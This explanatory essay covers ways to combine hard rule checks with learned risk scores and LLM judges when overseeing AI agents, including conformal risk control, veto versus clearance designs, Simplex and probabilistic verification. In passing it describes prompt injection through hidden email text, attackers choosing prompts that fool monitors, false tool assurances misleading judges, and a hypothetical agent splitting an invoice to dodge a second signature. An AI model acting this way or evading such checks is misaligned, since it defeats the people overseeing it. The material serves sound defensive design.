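A risk score that has been accurate in the past can still be wrong about the next case. A company could promise that, on average, at most 10% of unauthorized requests will get through, but this is much weaker than a guarantee that no payment goes to an account outside the registry. The company can keep its promise even if the next fraud gets through, and even if the frauds that get through are always the largest ones.

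Conformal risk control gives mathematical guarantees that hold on average, even for a score whose inner workings are unknown. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) showed that the method works for any model, good or bad, without assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

Suppose the company collects 99 past unauthorized requests that the classifier did not train on. These are the calibration cases. For each possible threshold *t*, it counts *k*(*t*), the number of them that score below *t* and would therefore have gone through. Raising *t* can only increase this count. The company then chooses a risk budget, say 10%, and takes the highest threshold for which

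(*k*(*t*) + 1) / (99 + 1) ≤ 0.10.

If the threshold lets through at most nine of the 99 unauthorized requests, the probability that the next unauthorized request gets through is at most 10%.

The added 1 in the formula stands for the next request, which the company counts in advance as a miss. Together with the 99 old requests, this makes 100. If nothing distinguishes the new request from the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 100, so its chance of getting through is the share of the 100 that get through. The rule keeps this share at or below 10% even if the new request is a miss. The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 100 cases would be just as probable in any other order. In practice, future cases have to resemble the calibration cases.

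*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the 10% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over the next request. A company that happened to collect 99 clumsy frauds could end up with a threshold that misses far more than 10% of frauds. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a stronger guarantee that keeps the true risk within the limit for all but a chosen fraction of possible samples. This guarantee needs a stricter threshold and usually more data.

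Calibration data is hard to collect when the harm is rare. With *n* calibration cases, the smallest budget the method can certify is 1/(*n* + 1), so the company's 99 frauds can support a 1% budget only if the threshold catches all of them. If 1 in 1,000 requests is fraudulent, the company would have to examine about 99,000 requests to find that many.

Calibrating on all requests instead changes what the budget guarantees. If only 0.1% of requests are unauthorized, approving everything satisfies a 1% budget. Feng and colleagues calibrate on all proposed actions and interpret a budget of 0.01 to mean that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. However, their formula also counts refused actions in the total. If the system carries out half of all proposals, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful. Bounding the harmful share of those actions directly is harder,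 because that share can rise or fall as the threshold goes up, and Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their method can fail badly for losses that behave this way. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such losses, but also requires the procedure for choosing the threshold to be stable.

A low average violation rate can also hide violations in the fields that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice after hidden text in an email has changed the account number. The amount, date and message may all be fine, so the average over fields looks good. If a kind of field makes up a fraction *p* of all fields, an overall budget α allows a violation rate of up to α/*p* in that kind. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as recipients and accounts,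 were about 12% of the total in the paper's data, so a 1% budget could allow about 8% of them to be wrong. In one test with a 10% budget, the overall violation rate was only 2.9%, but every attacked destination field got through.

The proposed remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of field. In replays of recorded runs from six models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.7% to zero, but it also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields. Task success fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the system rejected flagged calls, and to 25.2% when it restored a trusted value instead. Passwords and other credentials were too rare to certify separately, with no more than 22 in any calibration set.

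### When new cases stop resembling the old ones

The company might change its invoicing software, start buying abroad, or face a new kind of fraud. Rahman and colleagues show that with a budget of α, the new risk is at most α plus the total variation distance between old and new cases, which is the largest difference between any event's old and new probabilities. With a 2% budget and a distance of 0.05, the risk could reach 7%. But nobody can measure the distance for a kind of fraud that has not happened yet.

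The guarantee can hold even when conditions change. Without recalibration, the field-by-field thresholds stayed within a 2% budget in all eight tests with new attacks or models, and in all 24 with unfamiliar tools. The scores did worse than chance when attackers avoided leaving the fraudulent value in readable text, because they had depended heavily on matching that text. With a fixed threshold of the usual kind, 4.8% of all destination fields then went through with a value the attacker had changed, and 60% did in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought the rate down to 0.04%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields. Conformal calibration can therefore keep its guarantee even with a poor score, but the resulting system may be of little use.

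Copies of one model make the same mistakes. If three independent judges each miss 10% of frauds, all three miss the same one only 0.1% of the time, but three identical copies all miss it 10% of the time. Using different models helps less than using independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) polled 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, and models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer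 87% of the time.

This means the company's misses come in batches. A fraudster who finds a wording that scores low can send it to every business that uses the same classifier. The calibration sample recorded each old fraud only once, so it doesn't show that a new one could arrive a thousand times.

Third, whoever writes the input can break the assumption. A thief controls the invoice and the covering email, and an agent writes the explanation that accompanies its request. Either can change a score that depends on wording, though neither can change the registry this way. Suppose low scores are ten times rarer for frauds than for honest requests, so a low score is strong evidence that a request is honest. If thieves then copy old invoices so well that 90% of their requests score low, a low score becomes almost no evidence of honesty, and the company may not notice the change. When Rahman and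 colleagues tested attackers who picked the least detectable of several successful prompts, a single fixed threshold allowed violation rates of 3.6% to 6.5% against a budget of 2%, while the field-by-field thresholds allowed none. They excluded attackers who optimize prompts using a model's internal gradients, and training an agent against a judge puts the judge's scores under even more pressure.

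A judge may also have less and less evidence to work with. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

### What a score can find that a check cannot

Despite these weaknesses, a score can use evidence that no fixed rule covers. Wang and Gao note that sending data through a tool may be a necessary login step or an unauthorized disclosure. The record of the call can look the same in both cases, which differ in what the user asked for and what the agent had been told.

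Intent is similarly hard to check with a rule. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that taps "Transfer" when the user only wanted to chat. A rule that stops every transfer would catch this, but it would also interrupt everyone who wanted to send money. When they replaced the model that decides what to do about risky actions with a rule-based version, the system exceeded its 5% risk budget at every threshold they tried. A program can sometimes settle questions of intent in a test. AgentDojo, one of the datasets in *Agent Safety From Within*, automatically checks whether an agent carried out a malicious instruction. This works because the testers planted the instruction and know what following it would look like, information that a company with a live agent doesn't have.

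A score can also respond to a harm that no rule covers. Suppose payments above $10,000 need a second manager's signature, and the agent splits a $30,000 invoice into four parts with different invoice numbers. Each part goes to a registered account, has one valid signature and appears in the log only once. An LLM judge that reads the four requests together may recognize an attempt to avoid the second signature, even if its instructions never mention splitting. The company cannot say how often the judge would catch this, because it has no past cases to calibrate on. Once the company has found one case, it can add a hard check on the total of recent payments to the same supplier, which can catch the next attempt of that kind.

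## Ways to combine checks and scores, and what happens to the guarantee

The hard checks and the classifier miss different frauds, so the finance department has good reason to use both. Depending on how the department connects them, the company could pay as few as 2 unauthorized requests in 100,000 or as many as 28, and 28 is more than it would pay using either one alone.

Take the earlier example of 100,000 requests, 100 of them unauthorized, and a classifier that gives a high score to 90% of the unauthorized requests and 1% of the legitimate ones. A request fails the check if it fails the registry lookup, the signature test or the log search. Of the unauthorized requests, 80 fail, and so do 0.5% of the legitimate ones, perhaps because a supplier has just changed banks. Assume for now that the classifier's errors are independent of the check's, so it misses 10% of unauthorized requests whether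 or not they passed the check. The requests then divide like this:

| Check | Score | Unauthorized | Legitimate | Share unauthorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | High | 72 | 5 | 94% |
| Fails | Low | 8 | 495 | 1.6% |
| Passes | High | 18 | 994 | 1.8% |
| Passes | Low | 2 | 98,406 | 0.002% |

Used alone, the check guarantees that the company never pays a request that failed it. Whether that guarantee still holds once the score is added depends on how the two are combined.

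### Veto

In a veto, either the check or the score can block a payment, and neither can undo the other's block. The company pays only the requests in the bottom row, so it makes 2 unauthorized payments and blocks 1,494 legitimate ones. The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, because no score can release a request that failed the check.

Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* (2026) gives working code for a veto. A language model classifies a user's message as safe, review or block, and then a few lines of code search the message for email addresses, phone numbers and banned words. A match can change the verdict only to block. In the sample run, the model classifies a message containing an email address as safe, and the code blocks it but keeps the model's reasoning, so an auditor can see that the two verdicts differed. The guarantee covers only what the code can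 match, so an address spelled out in words might well get through.

### Clearance

In clearance, a low risk score can let through a request that failed the check. The company blocks only the requests in the top row, which fail the check and score high. False positives drop from 500 with the check alone to 5. But the company now pays 28 unauthorized requests. Of these, 20 passed the check, and the check alone would have blocked the other 8.

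If the check's coverage is *c* and the score misses a fraction *m* of harmful cases, the share of harmful cases that get through is

veto: (1 − *c*)*m*

clearance: (1 − *c*) + *cm*.

The term *cm* is the damage to the guarantee. "No request that failed the check goes out" becomes "about 10% of the unauthorized ones that failed go out", and even this holds only while the classifier's miss rate stays at 10%. Thieves have every reason to raise it. If they learn to get a low score every time, *m* becomes 1:

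| Arrangement | Unauthorized requests paid | Legitimate requests blocked | Unauthorized requests paid if thieves always score low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 20 | 500 | 20 |
| Score alone | 10 | 999 | 100 |
| Veto | 2 | 1,494 | 20 |
| Clearance | 28 | 5 | 100 |

A company that used the classifier only to veto requests would then be no worse off than without it. If the classifier could instead clear requests that failed the check, the check would still fail 80 unauthorized requests, but the classifier would clear them and the company would pay them all.

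Software developers have tried clearance on a large scale. Static analyzers, which look for bugs in code without running it, raise so many false alarms that developers now use language models to dismiss some of them. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that the best such method removed 94% to 98% of false alarms in an industrial setting. With DeepSeek as the model, the method's recall was 0.86, so it also dismissed roughly one in seven real bugs.

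*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one that leaves the decision to an analyzer, using 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed between 11 and 18 of the 40 bugs, depending on the method. These methods were still 2.0 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall than leaving the decision to the analyzer, because most of the warnings were false alarms and they dismissed more of those.

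One bug that both a language model and human reviewers had overlooked shows how a convincing explanation can be wrong. The driver checks that a user-supplied number is at most 16, then uses it to limit a loop that writes to a list with 16 places. This check looks sufficient but isn't, because the number is a 64-bit integer that can be negative. The value −4,294,967,279 passes the check, but the program then shortens it to 32 bits, which turns it into 17, and the loop writes past the end of the list.

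In Li and colleagues' own system, EVIDENT, the language model instead writes a small program, called a harness, that contains the relevant piece of the driver and sets up the conditions it runs in. A precise analyzer then checks whether any input value can cause the error in the harness. EVIDENT dismisses the warning only if the harness passes several validation tests and the analyzer rules the error out. With four language models, it dismissed 78 to 102 of the 160 false alarms and none of the 40 bugs.

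In effect, EVIDENT clears a failed check with a more precise check instead of a score. This isn't a full guarantee, because the harness could leave out the conditions that trigger the bug. The validation tests look for common mistakes of this kind but don't prove that there are none. Missing 0 of 40 bugs is much better than missing 11, but it is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

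### Tiers

In a tiered arrangement, the check decides the clear cases and the classifier scores only the rest. The guarantee depends on which of the check's results is final. If a failure is final and the classifier scores the requests that passed, the arrangement gives the same results as a veto. If a pass is final and the classifier scores the requests that failed, it gives the same results as clearance.

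The second design is tempting because the classifier would examine only 580 requests, compared with about 99,420 in the first. The difference matters if the score comes from an LLM judge that takes several seconds per case.

A check can also have more than two results. The company might block every failure, pay requests under $100 to registered accounts immediately, and score everything else. The guarantee still holds because a failed check still blocks the payment. But the classifier no longer screens those small payments. A thief who gets an account into the registry and learns about the limit can send repeated $99 invoices.

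### The check's result as an input to the score

The company could instead give the check's result to the classifier as one more piece of evidence. If the combined classifier is calibrated, its scores are the percentages in the last column of the first table, and the threshold determines which rows are blocked. Blocking at 50% stops only the top row, as clearance does, while blocking at 1% stops the top three rows, as a veto does. At 1.7%, the company blocks exactly the requests the classifier would have flagged without the check, so the registry, the signatures and the log no longer affect any decision. An employee who raises the threshold from 1% to 1.7% to reduce alarms may not realize that this ends the guarantee.

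Real classifiers use many features, and these can outweigh a failed check. In a model that adds up evidence on a log-odds scale, a failure here adds ln(0.80/0.005), or about 5.1. Reassuring features outweigh the failure if they subtract more than 5.1 in total, and many of them come from the email, which the thief writes. To keep the guarantee, the company would have to ensure that no combination of other features can bring a failed request below the threshold. The simplest way is to use a rule outside the model to block every request that fails the check.

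LLM judges can also be misled by false evidence from tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models audit C and C++ functions for security flaws, with notes from a static analyzer. The notes were either true, false assurances that a missing safeguard was present, or false warnings that an existing safeguard was missing. True notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which could be chance. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the safeguard and found it. Liu and Gao again found this difference between assurances and warnings when they repeated the test on seven new models.

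Telling a model to treat assurances as claims to verify worked on the first set of functions but not on a new one. A better method was to have the model check each note in a separate call and then show it which notes turned out to be false. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, though the gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

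These tests used short pieces of code, so their results may not apply to payment requests. Still, a judge that reads "account found in registry" may examine the emails less carefully, which would be most harmful when a fraudster has changed the registry. If the judge's purpose is to catch what the check missed, it may be better not to show it the check's result.

### The score as a router

A score can also route requests without allowing or blocking them itself. Suppose the company blocks every request that fails the check and sends those that pass but score high to an employee. She receives 1,012 requests, 18 of them unauthorized. If she catches 15 of the 18, the company pays 5 unauthorized requests, the 3 she missed and 2 that passed the check with low scores and never reached her. It also pays most of the 994 legitimate requests she reviews, after a delay. The guarantee holds because she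 cannot release a request that failed the check. If she also received the failed requests and could release them, the guarantee would depend on her judgment.

Routing can also destroy the guarantee if the company tries to save money on an expensive check by running it only on requests with high scores. It then blocks only requests that score high and fail, so it pays 28 unauthorized requests, the same number as with clearance. No one has overruled a failed check, but 8 requests that would have failed were never checked. A company can safely use a score to trigger additional checks, but not to skip the check that the guarantee depends on.

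### When the errors are correlated

The figure of 2 for the veto was based on the assumption that the classifier's errors are independent of the check's. This assumption is probably too optimistic, because a thief skilled enough to get a registry entry changed may also write more convincing emails.

Suppose all 10 of the frauds that the classifier misses are among the 20 that pass the check. The veto then lets through 10, and clearance lets through 20. If all 10 are instead among the 80 that fail the check, the veto lets through none and clearance lets through 30. The two numbers always add up to 30, the 20 frauds that the check misses plus the 10 that the score misses, so any correlation that lets more fraud through under one arrangement reduces it by the same amount under the other. The guarantee doesn't depend on correlation, because under a veto the company never pays any of the 80 frauds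 that fail the check.

False positives also change. If new bank details raise the classifier's score, all 500 legitimate requests that fail the check may score high. The veto would then block 999 legitimate requests instead of 1,494, and clearance would block 500 instead of 5.

Engineers who design protection systems face the same difficulty. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some situations are harder to handle than others. When one system fails, the situation was probably hard, so the other system is more likely to fail too, even if different teams built them. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands will therefore generally fail together more than once in a million demands.

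Littlewood and Rushby found that multiplication does work if one system is simple enough that it might be perfect, meaning that it would never fail however long it ran. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults, while the secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler. Let *p*ₐ be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and *p*ᵦ the probability that the simple system has any fault at all. Then

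P(both fail on a demand) ≤ *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ.

Both systems can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one has a fault. That fault would be in the design, so a hard demand doesn't make it more likely to exist.

The finance department could use this to describe how much it trusts the registry lookup. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the lookup software has a bug that would ever pass an unregistered account. If the classifier misses 10% of unauthorized requests to such accounts, the chance that the next such request gets through a veto is at most 0.1%. If thieves always get low scores, the chance is at most 1%. The calculation treats both probabilities as known, and an assessor who is unsure about them must also consider that both estimates could be wrong for the same reason. The calculation doesn't apply to thieves whose accounts are in the registry.

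### Simplex: what to do after a veto

A veto is useful only if the system can do something safe after it blocks an action. The finance department can simply hold the money, while an autopilot cannot hold an aircraft still until someone reviews its last command. The Simplex architecture (Sha, 2001) addresses this problem with two controllers. A complex controller that performs well, but that nobody can fully verify, runs the system most of the time. A simple, verified controller takes over before the complex one can do serious damage.

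Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with an example in which a programmer has proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot do the same for a fast one. The system runs the fast program first, allowing it to rearrange the items but not to add, delete or change any. It then checks in one pass whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, whatever the fast program does. Sha notes that a person could take the fast program's place.

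Control is harder than sorting because there may be no way to test whether a command is correct. Simplex instead tests whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, which is easier to check. If it could, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one. If it might not, the system rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

The recovery region is the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. It lies inside the limits of what is safe, and the switch has to happen at its edge. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) gives the example of a model car that is three meters from a wall and traveling toward it at three meters per second, which is safe now but won't be a second later.

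For some systems, engineers can calculate the region where the simple controller can safely take over. Foo explains the method in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper. Engineers use a Lyapunov function *V*, a quantity somewhat like energy that keeps falling while the simple controller is in charge. They find the largest *v* for which every state *x* with *V*(*x*) ≤ *v* is within the system's limits. If the simple controller takes over anywhere in that region, *V* can only fall, so the system stays inside and settles down.

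The simple controller can be a single fixed maneuver. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which uses a fixed roll-and-pull to prevent aircraft from flying into the ground. According to Sha, the backup to the Boeing 777's new flight control software uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years.

Sha also had an argument for spending money on a simple backup instead of several complex versions. Slides from the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity* give his model of reliability, the probability that software runs for a time *t* without failing:

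*R* = *e*^(−*kCt*/*E*),

where *C* is the software's complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. Suppose *kCt*/*E* is 0.1 when one team has the whole budget. Its program has a reliability of about 90%. If three teams split the budget and the system takes a majority vote, each program's reliability falls to 74% and the vote's to 83%, even if the programs fail independently. A component one-tenth as complex, built with a third of the budget, would reach 97%. The numbers are invented and the model is crude, but it gives a reason to put the most careful work into something small.

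According to Sha, the guarantee holds only if the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and the simple one always runs in time and works under every fault the designers have planned for. Crenshaw adds that Simplex can protect only properties that the system can observe. In one early prototype, which balanced a pendulum on a moving cart, a faulty sensor could have made the pendulum fall without the system switching controllers. Horizon had the same weakness, because it made a sensible comparison using a false record.

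Later designs relax some of Sha's requirements. In the traditional version, the simple controller keeps control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) allows control to return to a neural network and retrains the network when it has behaved unsafely. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup controller with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks provably kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds its runtime protection on Simplex, because complete verification of realistic systems with learned components remains infeasible.

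An AI agent may also need a recovery region. Suppose an agent is moving customer records from one database to another. Blocking it halfway could leave some records in each, which may be worse than letting it finish. A Simplex design would allow each step only if a short, well-tested program could still restore the original database afterward. A learned risk score could safely trigger the restoration early, but it should not be able to override the monitor's rejection of a step, because that would be clearance.

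### Probabilistic verification: a bound on the risk of breaking a rule

Simplex and the veto need a rule that software can test exactly, but some rules depend on facts that only a model can estimate. For example, applying the rule "Do not send confidential files to outsiders" may depend on a classifier's guess about whether a file is confidential. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, published in June 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes a method that applies the rule exactly and attaches probabilities to the facts. Before the agent acts, a monitor calculates an upper limit on the probability that the action would break the rule, and blocks the action if the limit is too high.

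In the researchers' main example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B, and sends the combined file to an outside vendor. A classifier puts the probability that A contains sensitive data at 0.9, and the probability for B at 0.2. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The monitor has a rule for how each command affects sensitivity, written in a logic language called Datalog. A redacted file is sensitive if the original was sensitive and the redaction failed, and a combined file is sensitive if either part is. So the agent leaks sensitive data if

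(A is sensitive and the redaction fails) or B is sensitive.

The method assumes the worst relationship between these facts that their individual probabilities allow, because the tool may fail on exactly the kind of data that A contains. In the worst case, the redaction fails only when A is sensitive, so the first part has a probability of 0.1. This also never happens when B is sensitive, so the probabilities add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%. If the facts were independent, the first part would have a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total would be 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop this email, but it would send it if it assumed independence.

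The difference can be much larger. If a redaction tool fails 10% of the time and the agent runs it twice, assuming independence gives a 1% chance that both runs fail. But two runs of one tool, like identical judges, tend to miss the same things, so the risk may still be 10%.

Finding the exact worst case means considering every combination of true and false facts. There are 2ⁿ combinations of *n* facts, which is over a billion for 30 facts. The researchers instead solve an easier problem, a semidefinite program, that uses only the probabilities of each fact and each pair of facts. Every real probability distribution satisfies this problem's constraints, but so do some sets of probabilities that no real distribution could produce. Its maximum can therefore be higher than the true worst case but never lower, so the bound is sound. If the monitor's bound is below the company's threshold, the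 actual risk is too.

The same calculation can include hard checks by treating their results as facts with a probability of 0 or 1. If the policy forbids paying unregistered accounts and the lookup finds that an account is unregistered, the risk is 1, and the monitor blocks the payment at any threshold below 1. For facts that come from a classifier, the company gets only the weaker guarantee that the probability of a violation is below the threshold.

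That guarantee also depends on the failure probabilities used in the calculation. The researchers suggest testing each tool on representative examples and using the upper end of a confidence interval as its failure rate. A tool that failed on none of 100 examples would get a rate of about 3% at 95% confidence. They also assume that an attacker cannot influence how often the tools fail, either because the inputs come from trusted sources or because the tools are robust to manipulation. They leave further validation of this assumption to others. The assumption clearly fails in the invoice case if the classifier reads the thief's email, because even a sound calculation would then use a probability that the thief had influenced.

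The researchers tested the method on 197 records of agents doing command-line tasks and 377 from another collection, ATBench. They excluded records too complex to calculate the exact worst case. At thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%, the method blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the threshold, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked did exceed it. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of the risky actions in the command-line tasks. The method took an average of 0.2 seconds on those tasks and 0.3 seconds on ATBench, compared with 1.0 and 7.2 seconds for Praline, an earlier sound method. Praline was faster on a set of problems about leaks in cryptographic software.

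These results are weaker evidence about actual leaks than they appear, because the researchers generated the classifier's probabilities and the redaction tool's failure rates at random and counted an action as a violation if its exact worst-case risk was above the threshold. A sound method catches all such violations by definition. The tests do show that solving the easier problem gives nearly the same answer as solving the exact one, and is fast enough to use while an agent is running.

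Assuming the worst makes a monitor too restrictive on long tasks. If an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, while under independence it would be about 64%. Information about how the files are related can help. When the researchers specified that the files in a task tended to be sensitive together, the method could rule out some of the worst cases, and at the 20% threshold 98% of its blocks were correct, compared with 61% for the simulation that assumed independence. Without such information, the monitor of a long-running agent may have to block nearly everything or keep asking the user for approval. The monitor also needs a rule for every command the agent uses, which is hard to provide when agents write and run their own scripts.

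## Formulas against expert judgment: the clinical and actuarial evidence

The finance department has to combine the evidence from the registry, the log and the emails into a decision. It could use a formula fitted to past payments, or it could ask an experienced employee to read everything and decide. Psychologists have compared these two methods for about a century, mostly on predictions about patients, prisoners and students, and formulas have usually done at least as well as experts. The studies did not compare hard checks with risk scores, so their results apply to AI oversight less directly than they seem to.

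### Meehl's question

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinical or actuarial methods predict more accurately, and this became the standard way to frame the question. Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will reoffend. In the clinical method, a person reads the file and forms an opinion in whatever way seems best. In the actuarial method, a rule combines the facts in the file according to how often similar prisoners have reoffended.

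"Clinical" and "actuarial" describe only how data are combined, whatever their source. An actuarial rule can use a therapist's impression as an input, and a psychiatrist who weighs laboratory results in her head is using the clinical method.

Meehl set conditions for a fair comparison. The expert and the formula must have the same data, since otherwise the test might only measure which had more information. The question must have few possible answers. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, notes that Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. Researchers must also test the formula on cases they did not use to build it, because a formula with enough adjustable weights can fit chance patterns in any small sample. According to Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, a very large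 sample or weights fixed in advance can also guard against this problem.

Researchers have often broken the first condition, usually to the expert's advantage. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) found that in most studies the experts had all the formula's data plus more, and that the formula never had more than the experts. A win for the formula is therefore stronger evidence than a win for the expert, who may have won because of the extra data.

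Perhaps the earliest comparison of a formula with expert judgment is a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offense and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favorable. By Recht's account, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists also judged the men's prospects. They predicted success about as well as the count did, but were much worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided.

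### Goldberg's profiles and Einhorn's slides

In 1965 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested how well clinicians could tell neurotic from psychotic patients using their results on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a true-or-false questionnaire scored on several scales. His best rule added the scores on three scales, subtracted the scores on two others, and classified the patient as psychotic if the result was 45 or more. On 861 new profiles, the rule was right 70% of the time. The 29 judges, who ranged from novices to experts, averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

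This comparison nearly meets Meehl's conditions, since the clinicians and the rule both had only the profile and chose between two answers. But their answers were scored against the diagnosis from the patient's own hospital, so the rule was predicting another clinical judgment.

Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study separated what experts notice from how they combine it. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal. They rated each slide on nine features they considered important and on overall severity. As Dawes and colleagues report, the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the nine ratings did predict survival, though only modestly. The pathologists had seen useful information in the slides but lost it when they combined it into an overall rating. The formula still depended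 on pathologists to examine the slides and rate the features.

More information does not necessarily help an expert. In a 1943 study that Grove and Meehl describe, college counselors predicted freshmen's grades. They had aptitude and personality test results and an eight-page form about each student's life, and they interviewed every student. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counselors did, and men's grades better.

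In Pennsylvania, interviewers rated prisoners before the parole board decided whether to release them. Dawes and colleagues report that none of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with failure on parole within a year, while a formula based on the type of offense, past convictions and prison misconduct reached 0.22. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes, so a formula can predict better than experts and still not be good enough to decide a case alone.

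### What the meta-analyses found

William Grove and colleagues published the best-known count in 2000. They collected 136 studies that predicted human behavior or health, from parole violations to heart attacks. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. Their strictest selection gave 48 comparisons, in which statistical methods increased accuracy by 13%. Recht reports how the results of both reviews divided:

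| Review | Comparisons | Formula better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136 | 63 (46%) | 65 (48%) | 8 (6%) |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

The "about equal" category includes some fairly large differences. Grove and Meehl's earlier report on the same collection counted 64 wins for the formula, 64 ties and 8 wins for the expert. It counted a study as a win only if the gap was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. Grove and Meehl also argue that ties should go to the formula because it costs less. That is fair when a good formula already exists, but building one requires collecting outcomes.

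The eight studies that favored experts had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts did better, but thought these eight results were most likely due to chance combined with the experts' extra information. Training and experience made little difference.

Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined systematic reviews of risk judgments and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and that 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many of the studies used a legal or administrative decision in place of an expert's actual prediction. Newer work also favors formulas over expert judgment, at least for crime. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a preregistered meta-analysis from 2025, covers 45,673 judgments from 31 studies that compared the two methods directly. The tools' total scores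 predicted violent offending, and offending in general, significantly better than unstructured judgment did.

Some of this advantage may come from structure alone. In structured professional judgment, an assessor rates a fixed list of risk factors and then decides how high the overall risk is. A summary by Palo Alto University describes an analysis that found no significant difference in accuracy between tools based on this method and tools that use a formula. The summary also reports that fewer than half of the people whom tools classified as high risk for violence went on to commit a violent offense.

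### Why formulas do better

Dawes and colleagues divide an expert's judgment into a part that a weighted sum of the evidence can reproduce, a part that is random, and a stable remainder that might reflect intuition about how the facts fit together. Studies consistently found that only the first part was related to outcomes. An expert who is tired or has just seen a shocking case may give a different answer to the same file, and this random variation only adds errors. A formula avoids it by always giving the same answer to the same file.

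Robodebt showed that a formula needs more than consistency. A good formula also takes its weights from outcomes. An employee who distrusts foreign suppliers may never learn whether their invoices are more often fraudulent, especially if she remembers one that was. Dawes and colleagues ask how many psychologists check their diagnoses against their clients' lives years later, and keep careful records when they do. A statistician can update a formula whenever new results come in.

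The exact weights matter less than one might expect. If every fact counts in the right direction and the facts tend to occur together, many different weightings rank cases in nearly the same order. This is why Burgess could get good results by counting. Still, Grove and Meehl found that fitted weights did best on average.

### Does scoring by averages settle the result?

Recht argues that statistical rules beat experts "almost by definition", because researchers score both by their average performance. Suppose the finance department wants the probability that each payment request is unauthorized. Let *p* be the predicted probability, and let *y* be 1 if the request is unauthorized and 0 if it is legitimate. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is (*p* − *y*)².

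Now put all requests with the same recorded data *x* into one group, and let *q*ₓ be the share of that group that is unauthorized. Under Meehl's rules, requests with the same data must get the same prediction. The average penalty for the group is then

*q*ₓ(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*ₓ)*p*² = (*p* − *q*ₓ)² + *q*ₓ(1 − *q*ₓ).

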